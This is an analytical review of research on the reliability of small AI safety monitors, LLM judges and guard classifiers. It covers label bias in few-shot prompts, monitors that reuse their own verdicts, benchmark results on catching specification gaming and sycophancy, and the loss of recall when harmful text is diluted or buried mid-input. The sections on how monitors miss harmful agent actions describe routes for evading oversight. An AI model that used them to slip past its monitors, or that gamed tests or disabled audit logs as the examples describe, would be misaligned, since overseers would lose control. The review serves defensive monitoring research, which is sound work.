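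A monitor that is unaffected by wrong labels may also fail to learn from a correct label that shows an exception. In Rostami's test with arbitrary labels, the larger Qwen2-VL model learned far more than the smaller one. The larger model would therefore be easier to correct, but wrong labels would probably mislead it more easily too.

### How many wrong labels will a prompt contain?

If 5% of an operator's labels are wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that all k demonstrations are correct is 0.95^k.

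| Demonstrations | Chance that all are correct | Average number wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 66% | 0.4 |
| 16 | 44% | 0.8 |
| 32 | 19% | 1.6 |
| 64 | 4% | 3.2 |
| 128 | 0.1% | 6.4 |

If 5% of labels are wrong, a prompt with 64 demonstrations will almost certainly contain a mistake, but its share of wrong labels will be the same, on average, as in a prompt with eight. Whether the longer prompt works worse depends on how the model uses the wrong labels.

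If the model copies the label of the most similar demonstration, it copies a wrong one 5% of the time, however many demonstrations there are. If it goes with the majority among the five most similar, it makes a mistake only when at least three of them are wrong, which happens about 0.1% of the time. With majority voting, adding demonstrations could make the monitor more reliable despite the extra wrong labels, because the five closest matches would be more relevant.

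In *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (2026), toy models still classified new cases perfectly when 20% of the labels in the prompt were swapped, even though they had memorised the wrong labels. The problems were artificial and much simpler than judging an agent's actions. GPT-J's loss of 12 points with half its labels wrong is a more realistic guide, but that error rate is ten times the one in the table. Random errors in 5% of labels are therefore unlikely to explain the large collapses in some small models.

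Human errors often follow a pattern, though. If the person labelling the demonstrations thinks that deleting a log is routine, they will label every log deletion SAFE. Most of the closest matches to a new log deletion will then be wrong, and adding more examples from the same person will reinforce the mistake. Five wrong labels on the same kind of action could do more harm than five scattered through the list.

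Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *More is not always better?*, blame accumulated noise for some of the decline in accuracy with many demonstrations. On a dataset of Chinese scientific papers, Mistral 7B's accuracy rose from 34% with no demonstrations to 66% with 20 or 30, then fell to 47% with 100 and zero with 200. Guessing would get some answers right, so the zero looks more like the result of unreadable output or an overlong prompt than of a few bad labels.

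Their evidence for noise is also indirect. The training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the labels, jumped at certain demonstrations, and they took the jumps as a sign of noise. But a correct label on a difficult case can also cause a jump, and they didn't compare clean labels with deliberately wrong ones.

They then trained models with a method called DrICL, which is meant to give noisy demonstrations less weight, but the formula as printed gives them more. It multiplies each demonstration's loss by exp(R/γ), where R is how far that loss exceeds the loss on selected earlier demonstrations and γ is a constant set to 11. A demonstration whose loss is one unit higher than that of the earlier ones therefore gets about 10% more weight.

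With 100 demonstrations, Mistral scored 47% originally, 77% after ordinary training on prompts with many demonstrations, and 87% after DrICL training. With 200 demonstrations, ordinary training did slightly better than DrICL, at 73% against 71%. Much of the improvement therefore comes from training on long lists of demonstrations, and the results are only weak evidence of how much harm wrong labels do.

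### Frequent and recent labels

Correct labels can mislead a model too. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) found that GPT-3 favours labels that appear often in the prompt (majority label bias) or near its end (recency bias). Most of these tests used the 2.7-billion-parameter version. When the prompt contained three positive film reviews followed by one negative, the model labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative, although half were positive. Reordering one set of four example reviews raised accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%.

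An operator could cause both biases while trying to fix a monitor. Suppose the monitor has five demonstrations but keeps flagging harmless file deletions. The operator adds three harmless deletions at the end, so the labels now run:

```
SAFE, UNSAFE, UNSAFE, SAFE, UNSAFE, SAFE, SAFE, SAFE
```

All eight labels are correct, but SAFE has gone from two labels out of five to five out of eight, and the last three are all SAFE. A biased monitor will lean towards SAFE on every action, including emails and payments. False alarms will fall, as the operator wanted, but the miss rate may rise for actions unrelated to deletions.

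Zhao and colleagues measure the bias by giving the model an input with no content, such as "N/A". With their two example reviews, one positive and one negative, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive, while an unbiased model would give it 50%. To correct for this, they divide each label's probability by its probability for the content-free input, then rescale the results to add up to one.

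Suppose the monitor in the example gives an empty action a 67% chance of being SAFE and a 33% chance of being UNSAFE. It gives a suspicious payment 57% SAFE and 43% UNSAFE, and passes it. Dividing the payment's scores by the empty action's scores gives 0.85 for SAFE (57/67) and 1.30 for UNSAFE (43/33). Rescaled to add up to 100%, these make the payment 60% likely to be UNSAFE, so the monitor flags it. The monitor had scored the payment as more suspicious than an empty action, but the demonstrations had shifted all its scores toward SAFE.

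In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, moving the threshold from 50% to 68% was enough to bring accuracy to 94%.

Qwen2-VL-2B copied the last label in Rostami's photograph test, which suggests that recency bias hasn't disappeared from small models. Zhao and colleagues showed that a small model can have such label biases, but they measured them mainly at one model size and saw large swings in accuracy in bigger GPT-3 models too. Their work therefore doesn't show that larger models lack these biases.

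### Repeating the text of an example

Some small models copy whole answers from their demonstrations. Sadani and Kumar (2026), in *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution*, used a 1.7-billion-parameter model to replace personal details in documents with realistic fake ones. Their prompt held three fixed demonstrations, each a real detail followed by a fake one. The model replaced a Chinese name, a Japanese name and a German name all with "Alice Johnson", the answer in the first demonstration. It also replaced a Chinese address with a Boston address from a demonstration.

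The developers had compressed this model to about one bit per weight, compared with 16 in many models. Sadani and Kumar repeated five of the failures with a version that used 1.58 bits, got identical answers and concluded that compression was not the cause. But that version is also extremely compressed. Only a test of an uncompressed version could rule compression out, and Sadani and Kumar don't report one.

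They then chose demonstrations in the same language as the input and varied them between inputs. The Chinese and German names now got replacements in their own languages. They report that all 482 calls succeeded, but their check only rejected answers that were empty, consisted of punctuation or repeated the input. None of the 509 answers in the original setup had repeated the input either, so the check could not detect the problem they were trying to fix.

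They acknowledge that the model still copied from the new demonstrations, which came from pools of four to eight per language. The copying was less obvious than before, but the model's fakes still lacked variety, which made them less useful for training. A program trained to find personal details scored an F1 of 0.346 when its training documents contained the model's fakes, and 0.506 when they contained fakes from a simple random generator.

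Ministral 3 8B, a larger model, also often gave a demonstration's answer instead of its own. For a monitor that returns only SAFE or UNSAFE, copying an answer looks the same as copying a label. A monitor that also gives reasons might report that the agent "switched off the audit log" when this happened only in a demonstration. An operator can catch such cases by checking whether the action appears in the transcript.

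### Models that see their own mistakes

A model that works through a long task also reads its own earlier answers. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025), models kept a running total. The prompt paired words with numbers, and on each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to the total. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, so an early error didn't automatically make later turns count as wrong.

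Accuracy still fell as the turns went on. To find out whether length or earlier mistakes were responsible, the researchers rewrote the model's past answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when all the past answers were correct, many models did worse at turn 100 than at the start, and adding mistakes lowered accuracy further.

With a perfect history, larger models were more accurate at turn 100, and those with over 200 billion parameters made almost no errors. But these large models also got worse as the share of mistakes in their history rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that predicting a likely continuation helps models learn from demonstrations, and that after many wrong answers, a likely continuation is another wrong answer.

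Switching on reasoning made a bigger difference. Qwen3 models with reasoning on stayed equally accurate even when every previous answer was wrong, and their written reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. This could be because their training rewards correct results, or because the software removes their earlier reasoning from the prompt. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not protect them.

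Asking models to check their earlier answers gave mixed results. It helped the Gemma 3 models at first, but the checking filled up their context and accuracy later collapsed. Keeping only the most recent turns in the prompt worked better. This was possible because each turn needed only the latest total.

Adding numbers is very different from real agent work. Sinha and colleagues also reviewed records of failed agents by hand and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled this pattern, though they admit that such judgements are subjective.

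### A monitor that reads its own verdicts

A monitor that checks an agent after every action may keep its earlier verdicts in the prompt. Each action and its verdict then closely resemble a demonstration, with a label that no person has checked. If the monitor approves a harmful deletion at step 5, its prompt at step 30 contains that deletion labelled SAFE.

Sinha and colleagues did not test monitors, and their results don't show whether a monitor would err towards misses or false alarms. Suppose an agent takes 49 harmless actions and then a harmful one. By then, a monitor with a false alarm rate of 10% will have written about 44 SAFE verdicts and 5 mistaken UNSAFE ones. The majority label bias would push its next verdict towards SAFE, making it more likely to miss the harmful action. The five mistakes might instead lead it to flag similar harmless actions again. Even a monitor that made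 no mistakes would have 49 SAFE labels in a row just before the harmful action.

A running total depends on the previous answer, but a monitor can judge a transcript without seeing its past verdicts, so the operator can remove them and keep all the evidence. If the monitor has to add up small warning signs over many steps, it can keep notes of what happened, such as "logging disabled at step 12", without a SAFE or UNSAFE label to copy. To test whether the verdicts do harm, an operator can have the monitor judge the same final action with its real verdicts in the prompt, with corrected verdicts, and with none.

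## Do labelled examples make small judges and monitors more accurate?

Most experiments on copying used film reviews, photographs or sums, but a few researchers have put demonstrations in the prompts of actual monitors and judges. Adding a few examples often makes a monitor flag more cases, or fewer, whether they are good or bad. Sometimes it also helps the monitor tell the two apart. Examples help small judges about as much as large ones on average, but small judges have bigger losses on individual tasks.

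### Testing 22 monitors on paired cases

AutoMonitor-Bench, which Yang and colleagues published in January 2026, contains 1,505 pairs of cases, 3,010 in all. Both cases in a pair come from the same task, but the model misbehaved in only one of them. A monitor therefore can't score well just by flagging requests that sound dangerous. The benchmark covers three kinds of misbehaviour:

- Safety and permission violations (1,172 cases), such as harmful advice or insecure code.
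- Sycophancy and bias (962 cases), in which a misleading hint, such as a user's certainty that the answer is D, led the model to a wrong answer. The researchers kept a case only if the same model had answered correctly without the hint.
- Specification gaming (876 cases), in which the model appeared to succeed while defeating the purpose of the task, for example by hardcoding the expected results of a program.

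The 22 monitors missed anywhere from under 10% to about 70% of the bad cases. Those that missed fewer tended to raise more false alarms, but the correlation of −0.54 accounts for only 29% of the variation, so many monitors were worse than others on both measures. Larger monitors were not reliably more accurate. Llama 3.1 8B and 70B both had very high false alarm rates, and the version of Qwen3 4B that reasons before answering missed far fewer cases than the version that doesn't.

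### A better monitor or a different threshold?

Yang and colleagues then gave four of the monitors a few labelled cases before the case they had to judge. The published template includes two examples, one good and one bad. The table compares this prompt with one that simply asks for a verdict. The last two columns are calculated from the published error rates.

| Monitor | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Balanced accuracy | Separation (d′) |
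|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% → 18% | 32% → 48% | 66.0% → 67.0% | 0.83 → 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% → 22% | 41% → 35% | 71.0% → 71.5% | 1.18 → 1.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% → 11% | 36% → 46% | 74.5% → 71.5% | 1.39 → 1.33 |
| Qwen3 14B | 30% → 30% | 39% → 29% | 65.5% → 70.5% | 0.80 → 1.08 |

Labelled examples halved GPT-4o-mini's miss rate, but mostly by making it more likely to flag any transcript, good or bad. Among 1,000 transcripts, 10 of them bad, it would catch about two more of the bad ones and wrongly flag 158 more of the good ones.

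The measure d′ ("d-prime") helps separate a change of threshold from a change in ability. Suppose a monitor forms a suspicion score for each case and flags those above a threshold, and that the scores of good and bad cases follow two bell curves of equal width. Then d′ is the distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations:

d′ = z(1 − miss rate) − z(false alarm rate),

where z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area below it. Moving the threshold changes both error rates but leaves d′ the same.

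Unlike d′, balanced accuracy depends on the threshold. It is highest when the threshold lies halfway between the two curves, and it falls as the threshold moves either way. With Gemini 2.5 Flash's original d′, a threshold low enough to cut its miss rate to 11% would produce a false alarm rate of about 43% and a balanced accuracy of about 73%. The change in threshold alone could therefore account for over half of the model's three-point drop in balanced accuracy.

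Qwen3 14B got better at separating the cases, rather than just applying a higher threshold. Its false alarm rate fell by 10 points while its miss rate stayed the same, and a higher threshold alone would have increased misses. The gain was largest for safety violations, where false alarms fell from 52% to 38% and misses from 14% to 11%. Yang and colleagues conclude that prompting mainly shifts the balance between false alarms and misses. That fits DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini, but not Qwen3 14B, the smallest of the four whose size is public.

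The labelled examples may not explain all of the improvement. Yang and colleagues also tested a prompt without examples that asked the monitors to quote evidence for any misbehaviour they found. Qwen3 14B did slightly better with this prompt than with examples, at 72% balanced accuracy, so it may just have needed a more detailed prompt. The other three monitors scored between 3.5 and 7 points lower than they did with the plain request.

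The examples in the test also varied with the category of misbehaviour, so the monitor probably saw the kind of case it was about to judge. It wouldn't have this advantage when watching a deployed agent, because the operator doesn't know in advance which kind to illustrate. Yang and colleagues used only a few examples, so their results don't show what would happen with dozens or hundreds.

### Is there a minimum size for using examples?

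*Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, March 2026) tested 37 general-purpose models as judges on 534 labelled items across eight tasks. In six tasks, the models had to spot undesirable output, such as harmful advice, personal information or a successful attempt to get round a model's safety training. In the other two, they had to decide whether two statements meant the same and whether an answer agreed with a reference.

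Two of Biskupski and Kleber's five prompts isolate the effect of examples. One sets out detailed criteria, and the other adds two worked judgments, one for each verdict, each with a short explanation. They conclude that guidance such as worked examples helps most models with at least 14 billion parameters, but that most smaller models can't use it. GPT-4o with the examples had the best score overall, an F1 of 0.96.

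The evidence for a cutoff at 14 billion parameters is weak. Biskupski and Kleber dropped weak judges before running the full test, which left only four open models of up to 14 billion parameters: Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral NeMo 12B and Qwen2.5 14B. Only Qwen2.5 14B did best with the examples. Elsewhere they write that complex prompts helped only Qwen2.5 14B and models of 32 billion parameters or more, which would exclude the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which isn't a small model, didn't benefit either.

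The scores may also overstate how well the prompt with examples works. On the 34 attempts to get round safety training, it often caused formatting failures in models of up to 32 billion parameters, and only 74% to 85% of their answers had the right format. But Biskupski and Kleber weighted each task's score by the number of usable answers, so these failures reduced the task's weight instead of counting as errors. An operator would still have to decide what to do with the unreadable verdicts.

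Qwen2.5 14B's result agrees with Qwen3 14B's gain on AutoMonitor-Bench, but the same developer made both models, so their training could be the cause. Judging ability in general doesn't rise steadily with size in this family. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, moving from Qwen3 1.7B to 4B brought a clear gain on two of four datasets, but none of the later steps, up to 32B, brought a statistically reliable gain.

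### Five examples for six small judges

A larger comparison by Omar, Dror and colleagues, *AltRA-Test* (November 2026), gives little support to the idea of a minimum size. They compared judges with human annotators on tasks such as detecting irony, rating summaries and recognising abuse. For each item, they took three people's labels, replaced one with the judge's, and measured how well the three labels agreed. On their scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

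The next table shows how that agreement changed when they added five examples to the prompt. It covers the six small models they tested on all 12 text datasets, with averages calculated from the published scores.

| Judge | Average change | Datasets with a rise | Datasets with a fall | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | +0.02 | 8 | 4 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.02 | 8 | 4 | 0.24 |
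| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.02 | 8 | 2 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3 8B | +0.04 | 6 | 4 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +0.02 | 7 | 4 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 14B | +0.04 | 8 | 1 | 0.09 |

All six improved slightly on average, and so did the five proprietary judges, by about 0.02. The two Qwen3 models gained the most, with the 8B version gaining nearly as much as the 14B. Gemma 3 12B gained no more than Llama 3.2 3B. Model family therefore predicts the benefit better than size does.

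But the small judges were much less predictable. Their agreement fell by 0.10 or more in eight of 72 cases, all with Gemma or Llama models. No proprietary judge lost more than 0.07 on any text dataset. With examples, Gemma 3 4B's agreement rose from 0.24 to 0.44 at recognising abuse in conversations but fell from 0.36 to 0.12 at rating the quality of prompts. Someone who tested it on only one of these tasks would draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

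The average gains rarely made a judge good enough to replace a person. Omar and colleagues pass a judge if they are statistically confident that replacing one annotator with it raises disagreement by no more than 10%. With examples added, none of the six judges passed on more datasets than before. Qwen3 14B went from five passes to four, even though its average agreement rose. Over 40% of the six judges' total gain came from a single dataset, on which human panels scored 0.90 and panels with a small judge still scored no more than 0.50.

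Omar and colleagues also varied the number of examples from zero to 15 on five datasets. Scores mostly changed little after the first three to five examples. The main exceptions were an irony dataset, where scores were more sensitive to the number of examples, and a speech quality dataset, where two Gemini models kept improving up to 15. Small judges did not generally collapse over this range, but a prompt with 15 short examples is short by current standards.

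*Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments* (2025) also tested judges with few examples, giving them one for each possible label, chosen from items on which the human evaluators agreed. The judges' agreement with people barely improved except in a few cases, such as Claude 3 Sonnet's ratings of summary fluency, where agreement rose from 4.5% to 35.6%.

One possible reason is that judges keep applying the standards they learned in training. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) reviews earlier work and finds it unclear how much judges use new information in their prompts or adapt to changed instructions. If a judge ignores the operator's definition of harm, a few examples of that definition may not change its verdicts.

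Choosing the examples more carefully might help. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called ALLURE, which repeatedly adds cases that the judge got badly wrong. But a list mostly of past false alarms could bias a monitor towards SAFE, so the operator would need to measure the rates of both false alarms and missed detections after each addition.

### Judging with a hundred examples

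*Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?* (Song, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) used far more examples, up to 128 in its main experiments. GPT-4o, then a leading model, graded answers to 200 school mathematics problems on a scale of 1 to 10. With no examples, two runs on the same answers often disagreed. Agreement improved with more examples, each consisting of a problem, an answer and a grade with reasons. The grades mattered, because adding ungraded problems and answers made almost no difference.

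A judge can agree with itself across runs and still be inaccurate, as it would if it gave every answer an 8. GPT-4o produced the example grades itself, and no human corrected them, so the examples may have taught it to repeat its own grading patterns. To check whether the judgments also got better, Song and colleagues asked GPT-4o which of two explanations it preferred. Comparing the grades with the problems' known answers would have been a stronger test.

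They report that at 256 and 512 examples, consistency stopped improving while quality, as rated by GPT-4o itself, kept rising. They found no decline but did not test a small judge. The small models that improved with hundreds of demonstrations did so on tasks such as sorting bank queries. It is still unknown whether a model of 8 billion parameters would judge better or worse with 128 graded examples.

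### When a judge's grades train another model

A shifted threshold has different consequences when a developer uses the judge as a grader in training. In one common method, the developer samples several answers to the same question, grades each one, and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose the grader gives a reward of 1 to answers it passes and 0 to those it rejects. With a miss rate m and a false alarm rate f, good answers earn 1 − f on average and bad ones earn m. The difference is

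J = (1 − f) − m = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1.

In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grading errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that if the errors are random, the strength of the training signal is proportional to J. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models graders by the same two error rates. When J is positive, the model still learns, but more slowly. When J is zero, it learns nothing useful, and when J is negative, it learns to give bad answers.

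By this measure, the examples in AutoMonitor-Bench's test would raise Qwen3 14B's J by about a third, from 0.31 to 0.41. GPT-4o-mini's J would hardly change, rising from 0.32 to 0.34.

But in a code-writing experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, false passes harmed training more than false rejections did. With J held at 0.3, the trained model scored 16.0 when most of the grader's errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false passes. It scored 20.8 when the grading was correct.

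To see why this might happen, suppose a model is still mostly wrong, and only 100 of its 1,000 answers are good. With GPT-4o-mini's original error rates, the grader would reward 68 good answers and 324 bad ones. With examples in its prompt, it would reward 52 good answers and 162 bad ones. The share of rewarded answers that are good would rise from 17% to 24%, although J is almost the same. So the same examples that would give a human reviewer far too many false alarms might make GPT-4o-mini a better grader. DeepSeek-V3's threshold moved the other way, towards more false passes, which would probably make it a slightly worse grader.

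In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs. In some runs, they replaced the usual program tests with a judge that read the code and predicted whether it would pass each test. They then evaluated the trained models on real tests.

| Source of the training reward | Best test score |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.487 |
| Judge with 4 billion parameters | 0.704 |
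| Judge with 30 billion parameters | 0.871 |
| Real tests | 0.900 |

The small judge produced about half the improvement that real tests did, and the larger one produced over 90% of it. Plesner and colleagues ran each judge only once and caution that the judges differ in more than overall error rate, so the gap can't be attributed to any one property.

Random errors did little damage. Reversing every test result in 30% of answer groups lowered the average score late in training by only about two points. Errors in individual answers or tests did more harm, lowering the score by around four or five points at a rate of 10%. Using the 4-billion-parameter judge lowered it by almost 20 points, which suggests that the judge's errors either were very frequent or followed a pattern.

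Systematic errors are the main worry with a fixed set of demonstrations, because the same examples influence every grade. If they lead the judge to pass any answer with a certain feature, training on its grades can reinforce that feature until it replaces the intended skill. In a controlled arithmetic test by Gupta and Joshi, the grader wrongly passed answers containing the word "python". The trained model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, versus 85.6% under correct grading.

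Error rates measured before training can also go out of date. In another study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a judge without reference answers rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers, but only 17% of a stronger model's. A developer who adds examples to a small grader therefore needs to recheck its misses and false alarms on the latest answers from the model being trained as training proceeds.

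## Do small safety classifiers miss more in long inputs?

Most small safety classifiers do miss more in long inputs. Thirteen guard models, which are trained to label text as safe or unsafe, caught an average of 76% of unsafe passages in 256-word inputs but only 25% in 32,768-word inputs. These inputs contained no demonstrations, so the drop comes from the text the guards had to check. It is less clear whether they miss more because the input is longer or because a smaller share of it is unsafe.

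### How a guard model works

Meta's Llama Guard (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) is an early small safety classifier. Meta started from Llama 2 7B, partly because a small model costs less to run, and trained it on about 10,500 prompts and responses labelled by its own testers. Llama Guard's prompt contains an instruction to check either the user's messages or the assistant's, a numbered list of harm categories, the conversation and the required answer format. The model answers "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it lists the categories. Each of those two words is a single token, so an operator can use the probability of "unsafe" as a score and choose the threshold for a flag.

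Later guards were trained on far more data. Alibaba's Qwen team used over 1.19 million examples for Qwen3Guard, according to its *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). The team also added a third label, "controversial", for text whose harm depends on the context. Controversial text counts as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode.

Guards are mostly trained and tested on short texts. Inan and colleagues trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens. *LongGuard* took its passages from 17 public benchmarks, whose average prompt lengths ranged from 8 to 182 words.

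### Recall at eight lengths

*LongGuard* tested 13 guards with 4 to 20 billion parameters. The researchers inserted short passages that the benchmarks label safe or unsafe into Wikipedia text that none of several guards had flagged. Input lengths ranged from 256 to 32,768 words, doubling at each step. The passage was at the start, at the end or at one of three points between them. Each length had 2,200 unsafe inputs and 1,600 safe ones. At 0.7 words per token, the longest inputs had about 47,000 tokens.

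The table shows the percentage of unsafe inputs that each guard caught at five of the lengths. The last column shows how each guard's false alarm rate changed between the shortest and longest inputs. Both Qwen3Guard models are in strict mode.

| Guard | Parameters | 256 words | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32,768 | False alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20B | 84 | 82 | 81 | 79 | 69 | 19 → 20 |
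| PolyGuard | 7B | 92 | 89 | 87 | 74 | 50 | 33 → 22 |
| GuardReasoner | 8B | 88 | 78 | 63 | 50 | 45 | 19 → 11 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 8B | 88 | 85 | 80 | 63 | 33 | 15 → 5 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 8B | 83 | 78 | 70 | 50 | 32 | 11 → 5 |
| Nemotron Guard V2 | 8B | 64 | 47 | 17 | 22 | 25 | 8 → 15 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 8B | 85 | 80 | 69 | 28 | 18 | 22 → 5 |
| Nemotron Guard V3 | 8B | 78 | 69 | 37 | 14 | 17 | 14 → 46 |
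| Nemotron Reasoning | 4B | 77 | 60 | 24 | 20 | 15 | 11 → 1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8B | 66 | 38 | 26 | 16 | 15 | 8 → 2 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12B | 56 | 25 | 9 | 7 | 7 | 7 → 1 |
| WildGuard | 7B | 86 | 76 | 14 | 2 | 0.1 | 16 → 43 |
| ShieldGemma | 9B | 41 | 22 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 4 → 0 |

Average recall fell well before inputs reached the length of a 20,000-token transcript (about 14,000 words). It was 64% at 1,024 words, 45% at 4,096 and 33% at 16,384. ShieldGemma labelled every 16,384-word input safe. Inputs that long exceed the context window of its base model, Gemma 2, which is about 8,000 tokens, but ShieldGemma's recall had already dropped to 7% at 4,096 words, which should fit.

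Nine of the 13 guards also raised fewer false alarms on the longest inputs. Their answers shifted towards "safe", so part of the drop in recall comes from a change of threshold. But Qwen3Guard-Gen also became worse at separating safe from unsafe inputs, as the distance between their scores (d′) fell from 2.2 to 1.2. Assuming the scores follow bell curves, lowering its threshold until it again flagged 15% of safe inputs would raise the share of unsafe inputs it catches from 33% to about 59%, still far below the original 88%.

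The researchers repeated the test on six of the guards with three other kinds of filler, using about 50 unsafe passages at each length. The table shows average recall in percent.

| Filler | 256 words | 512 | 2,048 | 8,192 | 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real chatbot conversations | 68.7 | 59.3 | 44.0 | 30.3 | 27.3 |
| Computer code | 83.7 | 77.0 | 66.0 | 57.0 | 49.0 |
| Chinese Wikipedia | 71.7 | 63.7 | 51.0 | 44.3 | 38.7 |

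With English Wikipedia as filler, the same six guards fell from 79% to 29%. So the decline occurs with other filler as well as encyclopedia text, though its size varies. At every length, the guards missed more unsafe passages in conversations than in code, which matters to an operator whose guard mostly screens chats.

### Did the larger guards hold up better?

The largest guard, gpt-oss-safeguard, did best, losing 15 points while the average guard lost 51. But Llama Guard 4, the second largest, ended with 7% recall, below most of the 7B and 8B guards. Of the two 7B guards, PolyGuard had the second-highest recall on the longest inputs, while WildGuard caught 2 of 2,200 unsafe inputs.

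Even gpt-oss-safeguard's lead isn't clear evidence that size helps. The model uses only 3.6 billion of its 21 billion parameters for each token, according to *Exstill* (2026). It also reasons before it answers, which might explain its lead. GuardReasoner and Nemotron Reasoning also write out their reasoning. GuardReasoner came third, but Nemotron Reasoning's recall dropped to 15%.

Google's Gemini models allow a closer comparison because they belong to one generation. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) gave three of them the same instructions for spotting requests for help with cyberattacks. The models were general-purpose and had not been trained as guards. The long inputs mixed a request with large amounts of code and ran up to about a million tokens.

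| Model | Miss rate, short | Miss rate, long | False alarms, short | False alarms, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 13.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Flash Lite, the cheapest of the three models, missed nearly five times as many harmful requests in long inputs as in short ones, while the two more expensive models missed slightly fewer. The short and long inputs used different requests, which could explain the small improvements but probably not Flash Lite's 44-point loss. This is better evidence that cheap models do worse on long inputs than the comparison of guards from different developers. However, it covers only one model family, and the most expensive model was not the most accurate.

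### Share of the input or absolute length?

A 100-word unsafe passage makes up 39% of a 256-word input and 0.3% of a 32,768-word one. The main test therefore changes both the length of the input and the share of it that is unsafe. *LongGuard* attributes most of the loss to the falling share, or dilution.

To separate the two, the researchers filled each input entirely with copies of the same unsafe passage, still increasing the length to 32,768 words. The table shows average recall for the 13 guards.

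| Input | 256 words | 32,768 words | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unsafe passage in harmless text | 76.0% | 25.1% | 50.9 |
| The unsafe passage repeated throughout | 85.4% | 67.5% | 17.9 |

The experiment shows that length alone does not stop most guards from recognising harm. It also shows that something other than dilution lowers their scores by about 18 points. Perhaps the longest inputs exceed some guards' context windows.

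But the remaining 33 points may not be due to dilution, because repeating the passage also puts copies at the start of the input, just before the verdict, and throughout the text in between. A guard that is poor at using evidence from far back would do well on the repeated version and badly on the original, even if the share of unsafe text had no effect. Du and colleagues found losses of this kind in small models even when they masked the filler.

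In *LongGuard*'s results, the guards' recall depended on where the harmful passage was. In 16,384-word prompts, recall was 31 points higher when the passage was at the start or end than when it was in the middle. For responses, the gap was 18 points. The passage's share of the text and the total length were the same in both positions, so neither can explain these gaps. In 256-word prompts, the gap was only 7 points.

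The researchers also grouped inputs by the share of the text that the passage made up. Recall on prompts fell from 73.7% when that share was at least half to 31.7% when it was less than 0.5%. This fits dilution, but the inputs with the smallest shares were also the longest. A more direct test would vary the number of copies at a fixed length of 32,768 words, then vary the length at a fixed share of, say, 1%.

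Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, varied the length of the input and the harmful share of it separately. They gave numbered lists of sentences, mostly from social media, to three general-purpose models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and asked for the numbers of the harmful sentences. The lists ran from 600 to 6,000 tokens in the main tests, and harmful sentences made up 5% to 50% of them. Recall fell as the lists got longer and as the harmful share shrank.

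That suggests length itself has an effect, but their task gets harder with length in a way that a guard's does not. At 30 tokens per sentence, with 5% of sentences harmful, the shortest list has one harmful sentence to find and the longest has ten. A guard only has to find one to give the right verdict.

Detectors can also do worse on long inputs when harm runs through the whole input. Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, tested a detector that needs no training. It runs a prompt through a language model and compares the model's internal state at the last token with its states for 100 labelled prompts, each at most 256 tokens long. The closest matches determine the score. With two models of about 4 billion parameters, the detector's average AUROC fell from 0.742 for prompts of up to 256 tokens to 0.554 for those over 1,000. AUROC is the chance that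 a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

These prompts were long without added filler. Ronchetti used a separate measure of text similarity and found that harm was about equally detectable in their first, middle and last 256 tokens, so dilution can't be the main cause. When Ronchetti compared the long prompts with longer labelled examples, the AUROC rose to 0.722, almost the score for short prompts.

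So most of this detector's loss came from comparing long prompts with short ones. A trained guard has no list of reference prompts, but training on short texts could cause a similar mismatch. The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than *LongGuard* makes: surrounding a passage with harmless text causes much of the loss in detection, but the passage's position and the guard's limited training on long inputs probably matter too.

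### From attention to verdict

*LongGuard* also traced the failure inside six of the guards by measuring how much attention the last token before the verdict gives to the unsafe passage, averaged over all attention heads. The researchers chose that token because the guard draws on the whole input there.

Between the shortest and longest inputs, the unsafe passage's share of attention fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1, while the filler's share rose. The longest inputs were 128 times as long as the shortest, so the drop would have been much larger if every word got equal attention. The guards still gave the passage more attention per word than the filler, but its share fell because there was so much more filler. When copies of the passage filled the input instead, its share did not fall.

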